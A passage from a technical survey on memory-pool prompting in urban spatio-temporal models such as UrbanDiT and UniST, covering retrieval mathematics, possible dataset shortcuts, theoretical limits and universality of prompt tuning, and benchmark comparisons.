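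A pool with three entries is small enough to work through by hand. Let the query be (2, 0) and the entries

- $k_1 = (1, 0)$ with $v_1 = (10, 0)$,
- $k_2 = (0, 1)$ with $v_2 = (0, 10)$,
- $k_3 = (-1, 0)$ with $v_3 = (-10, 0)$.

The similarities are 2, 0 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which add up to 8.52. Dividing by this sum gives weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they exceed one slightly because of rounding). The prompt is therefore approximately

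$$P = 0.87\,(10, 0) + 0.12\,(0, 10) + 0.02\,(-10, 0) \approx (8.5,\ 1.2).$$

It consists mostly of the first value, with a little of the second.

The model puts the retrieved prompts in front of the data. The printed formula for this step, $X = \text{Concat}(P_t, P_f, X)$, includes the time and frequency prompts but omits the spatial prompt $P_s$. The omission is probably a mistake, because the text describes three pools, an ablation removes the spatial prompt as a separate component, and the line above the formula also gives the spatial weights the wrong subscript. Checking the released code would confirm whether the model includes the spatial prompt in this step.

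#### What training writes into the entries

Nobody assigns a meaning to the entries. Training shapes them through the error alone, and the formula above determines how. Let $g = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial P$ describe how the error changes with the prompt, and let $s_i = q \cdot k_i$ be the similarity for entry $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_i\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\, g \cdot (v_i - P).$$

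The first equation means that a value changes in proportion to its weight. In the example, $v_1$ receives 87% of the correction and $v_3$ only 2%. An entry retrieved mainly for office weeks will therefore come to hold whatever helps with office weeks. The second equation means that training raises an entry's similarity to a query if moving the prompt towards that entry's value would reduce the error. Keys and values therefore specialise together. Any property of the query that separates cases where an entry helps from cases where it doesn't can drive this specialisation, including the daily rhythm and the size of the numbers.

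A retrieved prompt can therefore identify the current city, which a fixed "forecasting" prompt can't do. If weeks from city A always retrieve entry 17 and weeks from city B always retrieve entry 80, the pool works as a table of city labels, even though the developers never supplied any.

### Why a pool always returns something

Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so $P$ is always a weighted average of the stored values. Every coordinate of the prompt lies between the smallest and the largest number that the pool holds for that coordinate. The prompt also can't be longer than the longest stored value, since

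$$\|P\| \le \sum_i \alpha_i \|v_i\| \le \max_i \|v_i\|.$$

An input unlike anything in the training data still receives a mixture of the values already in the pool. Retrieval can combine these values in new proportions, but it can't produce anything outside their range or leave the prompt empty (unless the values happen to cancel out).

The weights don't reveal a poor match either. Adding the same number $c$ to every similarity changes nothing:

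$$\frac{\exp(s_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(s_i)}{e^c \sum_j \exp(s_j)} = \alpha_i.$$

Similarities of −98, −100 and −102 thus produce the same weights as 2, 0 and −2. The first set comes from an input that matches no key, yet that input retrieves the same prompt with the same apparent confidence.

The weights don't reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. If an unfamiliar input is equally similar to all the keys, each of the 512 entries gets a weight of 1/512 and the prompt is the plain average of the pool. But a familiar input that resembles many entries can also spread its weights evenly, and an unfamiliar input can concentrate its weight on one entry. If the query in the example were (20, 0), ten times as long as before, the similarities would be 20, 0 and −20, and the first entry would get practically all the weight.

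Softmax retrieval alone cannot indicate that no entry matches the input, so an auditor should record the similarities before the softmax and compare them with their usual range in the training data. A designer could also add an entry with a fixed similarity of 0 and a value of all zeros. If the other similarities were −98, −100 and −102, this empty entry would take nearly all the weight and the prompt would shrink to almost zero. The backbone also receives the input itself, so the model as a whole may still respond sensibly to unfamiliar data.

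### Where a shortcut could enter

UrbanDiT's training data contain several cues that could identify a dataset without any information about its traffic patterns. The grid datasets differ as follows.

| Dataset | Cells | Time between readings | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi flow, Beijing | 32 × 32 | 30 minutes | 97.5 |
| Taxi flow, New York | 10 × 20 | 30 minutes | 38.8 |
| Mobility flow, Shanghai | 20 × 20 | 15 minutes | 31.9 |
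| Crowd flow, Nanjing | 20 × 28 | 1 hour | 0.872 |
| Crowd flow, Beijing | 28 × 24 | 1 hour | 0.367 |
| Population, Shanghai | 32 × 28 | 1 hour | 0.175 |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 500. If the model received these readings without rescaling, the queries could separate most of the datasets by scale alone. Yuan and colleagues don't describe any rescaling, but it is common practice and the code may well include it.

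Suppose it doesn't, and that queries grow in proportion to the readings. If traffic in city C is counted every five minutes, a week of readings has similarities of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 to the three keys in the example, which gives weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 and a prompt of about (1.3, 3.3). If the same traffic is counted every hour, the readings are twelve times as large. The similarities become 2.4, 0 and −2.4, the weights 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01, and the prompt about (9.0, 0.8). Changing the counting unit therefore gives the same traffic a very different prompt. In a real network the queries wouldn't grow exactly in proportion, but the effect would probably be in a similar direction.

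Filtering the waves in the frequency query would not prevent this. Multiplying all readings by twelve also multiplies the strength of every wave, the average strength and the cut-off for the strongest fifth by twelve. The filter therefore keeps the same waves, but the numbers passed to the pool are still twelve times as large.

UniST, an earlier model from largely the same research group, does rescale its data. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *UniST*, state that they normalised all datasets to the range from −1 to 1. If they used each dataset's own minimum and maximum, as the wording suggests, the formula is

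$$x' = 2\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} - 1.$$

Dividing all the readings by twelve also divides the minimum and maximum by twelve, so $x'$ stays the same and the model can't use the counting unit as a shortcut. But someone has to supply a new city's minimum and maximum before the model can make a forecast there.

Rescaling also leaves differences between the datasets. UniST's taxi data for Beijing have an average of 107 and a maximum of 1,285, so the rescaled average is −0.83. The rescaled average is −0.95 for mobile network usage in Nanjing and −0.44 for traffic speeds in Changsha. Usage is very uneven, with a few readings far above the rest, while speeds are spread more evenly over their range. Because of this, a query could still differ by type of data. That may be legitimate, since speeds and phone usage do behave differently. It would become a data shortcut if, say, a city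 with unusually uneven speeds received a prompt learned from phone data.

The time between readings is a subtler cue. With hourly data, 24 time steps cover a full day, but with readings every 15 minutes they cover only six hours. The daily cycle then appears in different places in the Fourier transform, so the frequency query could reveal the recording interval and therefore which group of datasets the input came from.

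A mask can also reveal which dataset it came from, even though datasets and tasks are paired at random. The six grids all have different numbers of cells, from 200 to 1,024, and a flattened mask has one number for each position, so its length identifies the grid when the number of time steps is the same. If the attention network that computes the task prompt is sensitive to length, the prompt could encode the city as well as the task. A new city with a 20 × 20 grid would then resemble Shanghai only because their grids are the same size.

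A different problem, a task shortcut, could arise if training always hides the same proportion of the data, such as the half used in the tests. The model might learn to repair data when exactly half is missing and do worse when a single sensor fails for an afternoon.

These are only possibilities, and none is evidence that UrbanDiT relies on such a cue. An auditor can test most of them with little effort by changing the counting unit, padding the grid with empty cells or hiding a different share of the data, then checking whether the retrieved prompt and the forecast change. If the queries are computed from the network's noisy input, the auditor should repeat the check at several points during generation, because the noise at the hidden positions also affects retrieval.

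### UniST's assumptions about generalisation

UniST is a transformer that handles only prediction on grid data. It outputs the missing values directly, without starting from noise. In the first stage, it learns to reconstruct hidden patches under four kinds of mask: random patches, single locations over the whole period, whole blocks of the map, and the future. The second stage adds two memory pools, one for space and one for time.

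UniST's queries reflect what traffic researchers already know about cities. Two describe space: one condenses the immediate surroundings of each cell with a 3 × 3 convolution, and the other covers larger districts with convolutions 5, 9 and 17 cells wide. The other two describe time, using the most recent steps and the same time of day on previous days. Each pool handles two queries, so every input receives four prompts. The daily period is therefore specified in advance, whereas UrbanDiT's Fourier transform can also detect other periods if the input is long enough.

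Yuan and colleagues state three assumptions that explain why such prompts should help in a city the model has never seen.

1. Even if dataset B differs from the training data A as a whole, some small-scale patterns match: there are inputs $x_a$, $x_b$ and outputs $y_a$, $y_b$ such that $x_a \approx x_b$ and $y_a \approx y_b$.
2. Different patterns need different prompts, and the more two patterns differ, the more their ideal prompts $P^*$ differ.
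3. Some function $f_\theta$ maps each pattern to its ideal prompt, and training can find it by minimising $\sum_i \text{Distance}(P_i^*, f_\theta(x_i))$.

The first assumption is plausible, since most cities have rush hours, but it is only that good matches exist, and retrieval still has to find them. Take city C, the resort whose sensors count vehicles per hour. Its closest match in the training data by the size of the numbers is a week from office town A, but the weeks that follow them are quite different, so $x_a \approx x_b$ holds and $y_a \approx y_b$ fails. The training data also contains a good match, a week from resort B, but a query that depends on scale will miss it. The prompt helps only if inputs that the model treats as similar usually have similar outputs, which is a stronger condition than the one stated.

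The second assumption also depends on how one measures the difference between patterns. If the measure includes scale, one week of traffic recorded in two units counts as two distant patterns and should get two different prompts, but if it includes only the rhythm, both recordings should get the same prompt. UniST's four queries are meant to set the right measure in advance. They direct the model towards nearby cells and previous days, but they don't stop a network from passing on the overall level of the readings along with the pattern.

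As for the third, training minimises the prediction error rather than the distance to the ideal prompts, because nobody knows what those prompts are. A prompt that merely identifies the dataset may lower this error just as well on the training cities.

UniST's retrieval formula also differs from UrbanDiT's. As printed, it multiplies the similarities directly with the stored values, without a softmax:

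$$\alpha_i = k_i \cdot q, \qquad P = \sum_i \alpha_i m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the value of entry $i$. Taken literally, this removes the guarantee of a weighted average. With the three entries from the earlier example, the similarities 2, 0 and −2 give $2\,(10, 0) - 2\,(-10, 0) = (40, 0)$, far outside the range of the stored values. A query with no similarity to any key gives a prompt of zeros, so this version can signal "no match". The price is a greater sensitivity to scale, since a query twelve times as long produces a prompt twelve times as long. However, Yuan and colleagues later refer to these numbers as attention weights, which normally add up to one, so the formula may simply leave out the softmax.

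Yuan and colleagues also examined what the temporal pool had learned. The average weights on its entries were very different for two datasets from different domains. They take this as a sign that the model adapts to its input, but the weights would also differ if the pool had only learned to identify the dataset. In a second analysis, they averaged the inputs that gave each entry the highest weight. The resulting patterns were similar for crowd data from Nanjing and traffic speeds from Shanghai, which suggests that the entries respond at least partly to the pattern in the input and not only to its source. Both analyses describe what the pool retrieves, and only an intervention on the pool can show whether the forecasts depend on it.

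UrbanDiT's pool size is 512 entries, the size that worked best for UniST. On four traffic datasets, UniST improved as its pools grew from 128 to 512 entries but did not improve further at 1,024.

A related model, UniFlow, predicts flows on both grids and graphs and stores the patterns they share in common memory modules. This lets a road network with little data benefit from a city grid with plenty of data, but a shortcut learned on one could also transfer to the other through the shared memory.

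Training a pool only for accuracy does not favor patterns that will still hold elsewhere. *Memory-Enhanced Invariant Prompt Learning for Urban Flow Prediction Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) aims to separate stable patterns from those that depend on the environment, and it uses memory-based prompts to vary the environment inside the model's internal representations. This goal is closer than UniST's to what city C requires, because it treats some patterns in the training data as unreliable from the start.

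### Retrieval from a frozen memory

A memory doesn't have to be trained. In *SPT*, Bari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the language model T5 a memory that is a frozen copy of its embedding layer, the table that assigns a vector to every token in the vocabulary.

The method averages all the token vectors of each input to form a query. It computes the dot product of the query with every vector in the memory and retrieves the $k$ vectors with the highest scores. The model receives these vectors unchanged, followed by an ordinary learned prompt (if one is used) and the input text. One set-up used a prompt of 100 vectors, 10 retrieved and 90 learned.

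This top-$k$ selection gives the model separate stored vectors instead of the blend that softmax mixing produces, and the other entries have no influence. A tiny change in the input can replace one retrieved vector with another, whereas softmax weights shift gradually. But top-$k$ selection doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because it returns $k$ vectors even when all the scores are low. UniST credits the key-value design of its pools partly to *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2022), which presents a method for models that learn one task after another.

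The frozen memory is easier to audit. Unlike UrbanDiT's values, each vector retrieved from it belongs to a known token, so a person can list the words that the method added to an input. The memory also can't pick up coincidences from the new training data, because training doesn't change it.

Retrieval can still depend on which dataset an example comes from. Bari and colleagues phrase each task with a template, such as "Suppose it's true that ... Can we infer that ...?", and the query averages over the words of both the template and the example. Two datasets that pose the same kind of problem in different templates may therefore retrieve different words. The model could then take a task shortcut by learning to treat the retrieved words as a label for the dataset. Bari and colleagues observe that the prompts did not cluster by task, which is evidence against such a simple label but doesn't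 rule out a weaker dependence on the wording.

The memory raised average scores modestly in comparisons that isolate its effect. Bari and colleagues retrained T5 on 31 language tasks, with and without the retrieved vectors, and tested it on nine datasets it had not seen. The memory raised the average score from 48.90 to 49.61 for the small model, from 50.98 to 52.77 for the base model and from 59.61 to 60.99 for the large one. In another test, they trained only the embedding layer and the learned prompt of T5-Base on the GLUE tasks, then tested the model on six SuperGLUE tasks without further training. Adding the memory raised the average from 43.07 to 44.32, but some task scores changed much more. The score for working out what a pronoun refers to rose from 30.86 to 40.77, while the score for yes-or-no questions fell from 47.65 to 36.13.

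## Theory: what a prompt can change in a model

A prompt affects a frozen backbone only through attention, so the attention formula can be used to work out what the prompt can change. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use it to show that a prefix can't change how much attention the input tokens receive relative to one another within one attention layer. Other researchers have proved that prompts can make a transformer compute almost any function. The two findings are compatible, for a reason that also explains how a very small prompt can carry a shortcut.

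### One attention layer

Without a prefix, the output at position $i$ is $t_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. As in the first section, the score of position $j$ for position $i$ is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, and the weight $a_{ij}$ is $e^{s_{ij}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s_{il}}$ over all input positions $l$.

Now put one learned vector with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$ in front of the input. This adds $e^{s_{i0}}$ to the denominator and leaves the other numerators as they were. If position $i$ gives the prefix a weight of $\alpha_i$, the input positions divide the remaining $1-\alpha_i$ among themselves in the old proportions:

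$$a'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,a_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = \alpha_i v_0 + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i.$$

Suppose the traffic model has a frozen backbone and forecasts next Saturday from last Friday and last Saturday. The exponentials of the two days' attention scores are 3 and 1, and their values are (4, 0) and (0, 4), respectively. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is (3, 1). Adding a prefix with an exponential of 4 and a value of (0, 8) takes half the attention. Friday's weight falls to 0.375 and Saturday's to 0.125, and the output becomes (1.5, 4.5). The output changes a lot, but Friday still has three times Saturday's weight. No prefix can alter this ratio within the layer, but retraining the backbone could, because it changes the queries and keys.

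Although $v_0$ is the same for every input, $\alpha_i$ depends on the query and therefore on the input, so a prefix can react to a cue. If $k_0$ matches the queries that come from large readings, and $v_0$ pushes the output towards an office week, one vector is enough to produce the shortcut. This works only if the backbone's queries already distinguish large readings from small ones.

With $m$ prefix vectors, the added part can point in up to $m$ independent directions. Petrov and colleagues found, however, that the attention on each trained prefix position stayed nearly constant across inputs, so the prefixes used little of this freedom. A prompt from a memory pool has more freedom because its values change with the input, but it still can't change the proportions of attention among the input tokens in the layer where it enters.

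### Several layers

The output of the first layer is the input of the second, so a prefix can indirectly affect where the second layer attends. To see how, leave out everything between the two layers and let the matrix $H$ combine the second layer's query and key weights. Up to a constant factor, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$t_i'^\top H t'_j = \alpha_i\alpha_j\, v_0^\top H v_0 + (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\, t_i^\top H v_0 + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, v_0^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, t_i^\top H t_j.$$

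The third term can draw attention to particular positions, for example to all Saturdays. Only the last term compares the content of the two positions, and the prefix can shrink it but can't change $H$. So if the backbone has no rule for matching each day with the same day of the previous week, the prefix can't add one here.

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits on small transformers that generate sequences of digits. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Fully retraining the model to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while using a prefix of one vector for the same task gave 0%.

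Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the task. A one-layer model with four heads had learned to sort in either direction and to add one or two to each digit, but nothing in its input showed which task to do. Without a prefix, it was right on any given task about a quarter of the time, and a prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. The prefixes shifted the model's internal vectors into a separate cluster for each task, and Petrov and colleagues call such a prefix a "task selector".

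With a ten-vector prefix, a 40-layer model could even combine two skills it had only been trained on separately, sorting digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with exactly as many trained parameters got 0%, so the number of parameters can't explain the failure.

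These were small models on artificial tasks, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. They first described prefixes as "strictly less expressive" than full retraining, but changed this to "potentially less expressive" in the revised version of their paper.

### Proofs that a prompt can do almost anything

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that prompt tuning can approximate, as closely as desired, any function from sequences to sequences whose output changes at most a fixed number of times as fast as its input. This property is called universality. In the proof, they round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and construct a single transformer that can compute every one of them. The prompt selects which function it computes. Even if the input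 and output are each a single number rounded to ten possible values, there are $10^{10}$ functions to choose from. Better accuracy requires a finer grid, and therefore a larger transformer.

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses only one attention layer with one head. Its construction instead needs many or wide feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Their number or width grows in proportion to $\epsilon^{-d(L_p+L)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $L_p$ and $L$ are the lengths of the prompt and the input. With an error of 0.1, vectors of ten numbers and 20 positions in total, that expression equals $10^{200}$.

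*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) considers a transformer that is fixed in advance, so only the prompt gets longer as the required accuracy rises. The paper shows that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere (the set of vectors of length one). Functions from sequences to sequences need more layers, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length.

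In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) use one untrained attention layer with random weights. They solve linear equations to calculate a prompt that makes the layer approximate a given target function. The target functions must be reasonably smooth, and the size of the prompt vectors, their number and the width of the network trade off against one another.

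Other proofs rely on more specialised transformers. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that short prompts suffice for an eight-layer transformer if a special function replaces the usual nonlinear step in the first feed-forward layer. According to *Ask, and it shall be given*, a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

### Why the limit and the universality proofs agree

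Suppose the prefix has several vectors that together take almost all the attention. The output is then approximately

$$t'_i \approx \sum_s \beta_{is} v_s, \qquad \beta_{is} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_r e^{q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $s$ and $r$ run over the prefix vectors. The proportions among the input tokens are the same as before, but they hardly affect the output. The input now matters through its query, which determines the prefix vectors that the head reads.

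This turns the prefix into a lookup table for approximating a function $f$. Each key marks a point $x_s$, and its value stores $f(x_s)$. The head then averages the stored values, giving more weight to points near the input. Attention can measure nearness on a hypersphere because $\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, so a larger dot product means a smaller distance. Adding more vectors, with larger keys, makes the table finer. Hsu and Lai use the same principle to make their random network imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical method that predicts a value from nearby known values.

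Petrov reconciles his two results in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), by pointing out that the universality proof relies on how the input attends to the prompt, not on how the input tokens attend to one another. His earlier work with Torr and Bibi contains a simple example. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the single vector (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) can make a specially built transformer answer token 1 with 2, token 2 with 2 and token 3 with 1. The transformer only has to read the entry for the token it receives.

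The proofs also differ in what they assume about the backbone. Most universality results show that a suitable transformer exists, but people who train a prompt usually have to use an existing one. Hsu and Lai come closest to removing this assumption, but they construct their prompts, so their theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find them. Petrov lists further gaps: computers store numbers with limited precision, real transformers rescale their internal vectors while his proof needs very large ones, and nobody has established whether ordinary pretraining produces a universal model.

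There are proven limits to what a prompt can change in a given backbone. Wang and colleagues construct two examples that end in the same token but need different outputs at that token. In a single layer, the shared token produces the same query in both examples, so the prompt contributes a vector in the same direction to both outputs. Under certain conditions on the weights, they can choose the examples so that no prompt of any length fits both. They confirmed this on three small datasets, where lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point no longer reduced the error, while a small LoRA update brought it almost to zero.

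This suggests one way shortcuts could have an advantage in the traffic model. A prompt can respond to the size of the numbers in the first layer, because a single reading shows it, but it can respond to the weekly pattern only after the backbone has combined information from many positions into one.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the limits of prompting in terms of probability. In their account, a model trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each task and updates it as input arrives. A prompt serves as evidence that can make one of the known tasks almost certain, but it cannot raise the probability of a task that started at zero. They conclude that for some target tasks, no prompt is optimal and the weights must be changed.

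### Why training may settle on a shortcut

Suppose the backbone represents both the weekly rhythm and the size of the numbers. One prompt makes it choose a forecast by rhythm, and another makes it choose by size. All training data come from cities A and B.

| Input | In the training data? | Correct forecast for Saturday | With the rhythm prompt | With the size prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers, office rhythm (city A) | yes | quiet | quiet | quiet |
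| Small numbers, resort rhythm (city B) | yes | busy | busy | busy |
| Large numbers, resort rhythm (city C) | no | busy | busy | quiet |
| Small numbers, office rhythm (a new office town) | no | quiet | quiet | busy |

The training loss is an average over the training inputs,

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_P(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

so it depends on the prompt $P$ only through the outputs $f_P(x_i)$ for those inputs. The two prompts produce the same outputs in the first two rows and therefore have the same loss, even though they give opposite forecasts in the last two. For a model that samples its outputs, the same holds if both prompts lead to the same probabilities on every training input.

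The prompt that training finds then depends on the path training takes, and a simplified linear model shows how the backbone can determine this. Let the backbone represent an office rhythm as $+r$ and a resort rhythm as $-r$, and large and small numbers as $+c$ and $-c$. The prompt multiplies these signals by weights $p_r$ and $p_c$, and a positive sum produces an office week. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them in the ratio $r:c$, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its signal. After training, $p_r = \kappa r$ and $p_c = \kappa c$ for some positive $\kappa$, so rhythm contributes $\kappa r^2$ and size contributes $\kappa c^2$.

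If the backbone represents size twice as strongly as rhythm, with $r = 1$ and $c = 2$, the sum for city A is $5\kappa$. In city C the signals conflict and the sum is $-\kappa + 4\kappa = 3\kappa$, so the model forecasts an office week for a resort, at 60% of the strength of its forecast for A. If the backbone represented rhythm more strongly, the same training data would lead to the correct rule. This is only an illustration, because real prompts don't act linearly, but it shows that a frozen backbone can influence which rule the prompt encodes when two rules fit the training data equally well.

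### Does a small prompt protect against shortcuts?

A prompt contains far fewer numbers than a backbone, and theory supports the expectation that this leaves little room for memorising accidental details of the training data. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of input–output pairs any given transformer can reliably memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that this number has a ceiling however long the prompt is. For single-layer transformers, Wang and colleagues construct datasets of $n$ examples that require at least $n$ prompt vectors to memorise.

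Wang and Lin show in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* that a transformer of constant size can memorise $n$ pairs of length $N$ with a prompt of roughly $\sqrt{nN}$ vectors. Doubling the prompt would therefore allow about four times as many pairs, whereas the linear limit would allow only twice as many. A simple count suggests how the two results might fit together. If a prompt has $m$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, and each number has $b$ bits, there are at most $2^{bmd}$ different prompts. Yes-or-no labels for $n$ examples have $2^n$ possible combinations, so a backbone fixed in advance can memorise all of them only if $n \le bmd$. The number of examples can therefore grow faster than the prompt only if the bits per number increase with the size of the dataset.

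By this count, even a short prompt can hold a lot of information. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, contain about 1.3 million bits. Training may not be able to use this capacity, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes for classification tasks on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. On the random copy, the prefixes did barely better than always answering with the most common label. Separate classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors did better than the prefixes on the random copy, but no better on the pretrained model. The prefixes therefore seem to have relied on what the model had learned in pretraining. But Wang and Lin report that prompts on random transformers memorised finite datasets effectively, so the outcome must depend on the set-up.

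Prompt length can also matter in practice. Li and Liang found that performance improved as the prefix grew to 200 vectors for summaries and ten for descriptions of tables, then dropped slightly. The drop may be a sign of overfitting, but it isn't evidence for or against shortcuts, since a shortcut would have improved the score on their ordinary test data.

There is much less reason to think that a prompt's small size protects against shortcuts, because a shortcut needs hardly any storage. Memorising a thousand arbitrary yes-or-no labels takes a thousand bits, while choosing between two features that the backbone already represents takes one. In the sorting experiments, prefixes made such choices well. Even on the random copy of GPT-2, the prefixes appeared to learn which label was most common, which is a crude cue. A tight limit on size may therefore push training towards simple rules, and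 the accidental cue is often simpler than the real feature.

A frozen backbone offers some protection against shortcuts, because a prompt may be unable to exploit a cue that the backbone doesn't represent in a usable form, just as the prefixes couldn't give a model the ability to count. But a language model trained on a large body of text will represent many possible cues, such as length, format and topic.

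Robustness results for prompt tuning, covered in the section on unseen classes, domains and cities, can't settle the question alone, because the robustness could come from the small prompt or from the frozen backbone. These explanations lead to different predictions, so an experimenter can separate them by planting a cue, reversing it after training and measuring how often the output follows it. Even if limiting the number of parameters fails to prevent shortcuts, other restrictions might work. Do-Prompt, discussed two sections later, uses an information bottleneck, which restricts what information passes through and not just the number of parameters.

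| Change to the experiment | If small size protects | If the prompt selects a cue from the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the prompt from 100 vectors to one | the output follows the cue less often | the output still follows the cue if the prompt works at all |
| Keep the length and use a backbone that represents the cue less clearly | little changes | the output follows the cue less often |
| Compare learning the cue with memorising random labels | both fail at similar prompt lengths | short prompts fail on random labels but still learn the cue |

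The experimenter should also train a prompt of the same length on data in which the cue and the real feature vary independently. If that prompt follows the real feature, the original prompt was also long enough to do so, and the shortcut came from the training data.

UrbanDiT trains its prompts and backbone together, so a small prompt doesn't protect against shortcuts. If the backbone doesn't represent a useful cue at first, training can change the backbone so that it does.

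## Benchmark comparisons: one prompted model against specialised models

Benchmark results are the main evidence of how well a jointly trained model like UrbanDiT works, because proofs about frozen backbones reveal little about its performance. Yuan and colleagues, who presented UrbanDiT at NeurIPS in 2025, compared it with 28 other models, most of them built for one kind of data or one task.

### How the tests worked

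The most detailed results come from five grid datasets: taxi trips in Beijing (TaxiBJ) and New York (TaxiNYC), mobility in Shanghai (FlowSH), and crowds in Nanjing (CrowdNJ) and Beijing (PopBJ). Yuan and colleagues split each dataset by time, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and removed any overlap between the parts. A random split would make the test too easy, because it could put a taxi window from 8:00 to 20:00 in the training set and an almost identical one from 8:30 to 20:30 in the test set.

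The test data still come from the same cities, sensors and units as the training data. FlowSH is a partial exception because it covers only one week, from Monday 25 April to Sunday 1 May 2016. If its three parts follow in order, the training data end early on Friday and the test data run from Saturday afternoon to Sunday night. The model then has to forecast a weekend, although its FlowSH training data include no weekend days.

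In the forecasting tests, the model receives 12 readings and generates the next 12. Twelve readings cover three hours in FlowSH, six in the taxi data and twelve in the crowd data. The results include two measures of error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the difference between a forecast and the true value. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, while the root mean square error (RMSE) gives more weight to large ones.

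A diffusion model produces a different forecast each time it runs. Yuan and colleagues therefore generated 20 forecasts for each input and scored their average. They did the same for CSDI, a diffusion model designed to fill gaps in time series. This lowers the error considerably. If the forecasts are independent samples from the true distribution of outcomes, with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ forecasts has an expected squared error of

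$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big).$$

The mean squared error is $2\sigma^2$ for one forecast and $1.05\,\sigma^2$ for the average of twenty, so averaging twenty lowers the RMSE by 28%. Anyone who generates only one forecast should expect larger errors than the published ones. Averaging can also hide a shortcut. If half the forecasts for city C show a busy Saturday and half a quiet one, their average shows moderate traffic, which none of them predicted.

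Most of the baselines can't handle grids of different shapes, so Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset. They write that they trained UniST on all the datasets together, like UrbanDiT, and they report results for PatchTST, a transformer for time series, trained both ways. However, in *UniFlow*, a paper from largely the same group, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2024) list exactly the same error values for UniST on four of these datasets but write that they trained each baseline separately, with PatchTST as the only stated exception. It therefore isn't clear whether UniST was trained jointly.

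### Results on the five tasks

The table lists UrbanDiT's MAE, then the MAE of the best other model, which is UniST for forward prediction on TaxiBJ and CSDI in every other case.

| Task | TaxiBJ | FlowSH | TaxiNYC | CrowdNJ | PopBJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | 12.61 / 14.04 | 5.61 / 8.77 | 5.58 / 5.05 | 0.092 / 0.094 | 0.077 / 0.078 |
| Backward prediction | 11.57 / 17.40 | 6.00 / 10.65 | 4.71 / 4.83 | 0.099 / 0.094 (corrected, see below) | 0.071 / 0.082 |
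| Temporal interpolation | 9.38 / 12.29 | 5.03 / 7.94 | 4.62 / 4.33 | 0.083 / 0.071 | 0.061 / 0.055 |
| Spatial extrapolation | 8.10 / 36.66 | 5.44 / 15.53 | 4.91 / 19.56 | 0.099 / 0.34 | 0.084 / 0.18 |
| Spatio-temporal imputation | 7.83 / 7.92 | 5.07 / 4.28 | 3.63 / 3.86 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 0.049 / 0.046 |

UrbanDiT has the lower error in 17 of the 25 comparisons, ties in one and loses seven, all to CSDI. This is a good result for a single model that covers every task and dataset, especially as CSDI needs separate training for each dataset. But some differences are tiny. The forward-prediction errors on PopBJ differ by about 1%, and another training run might reverse their order. Yuan and colleagues state in their paper's checklist that they report statistical significance, yet the results tables contain no error bars.

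On TaxiNYC, CSDI has the lower MAE in forward prediction (5.05 against 5.58), but UrbanDiT has the lower RMSE (15.53 against 16.37). So UrbanDiT's errors are larger on average, but fewer of them are very large.

Yuan and colleagues report that UrbanDiT improves forward prediction by 11.3% overall. Its MAE is on average 7.8% lower than that of the best other model on each dataset, and nearly all of that difference comes from FlowSH. On the other four datasets the average gain is only 0.8%, because a 10% gain on TaxiBJ and a 10% loss on TaxiNYC cancel out. Compared with UniST alone, UrbanDiT does better on all five datasets, by an average of 21%.

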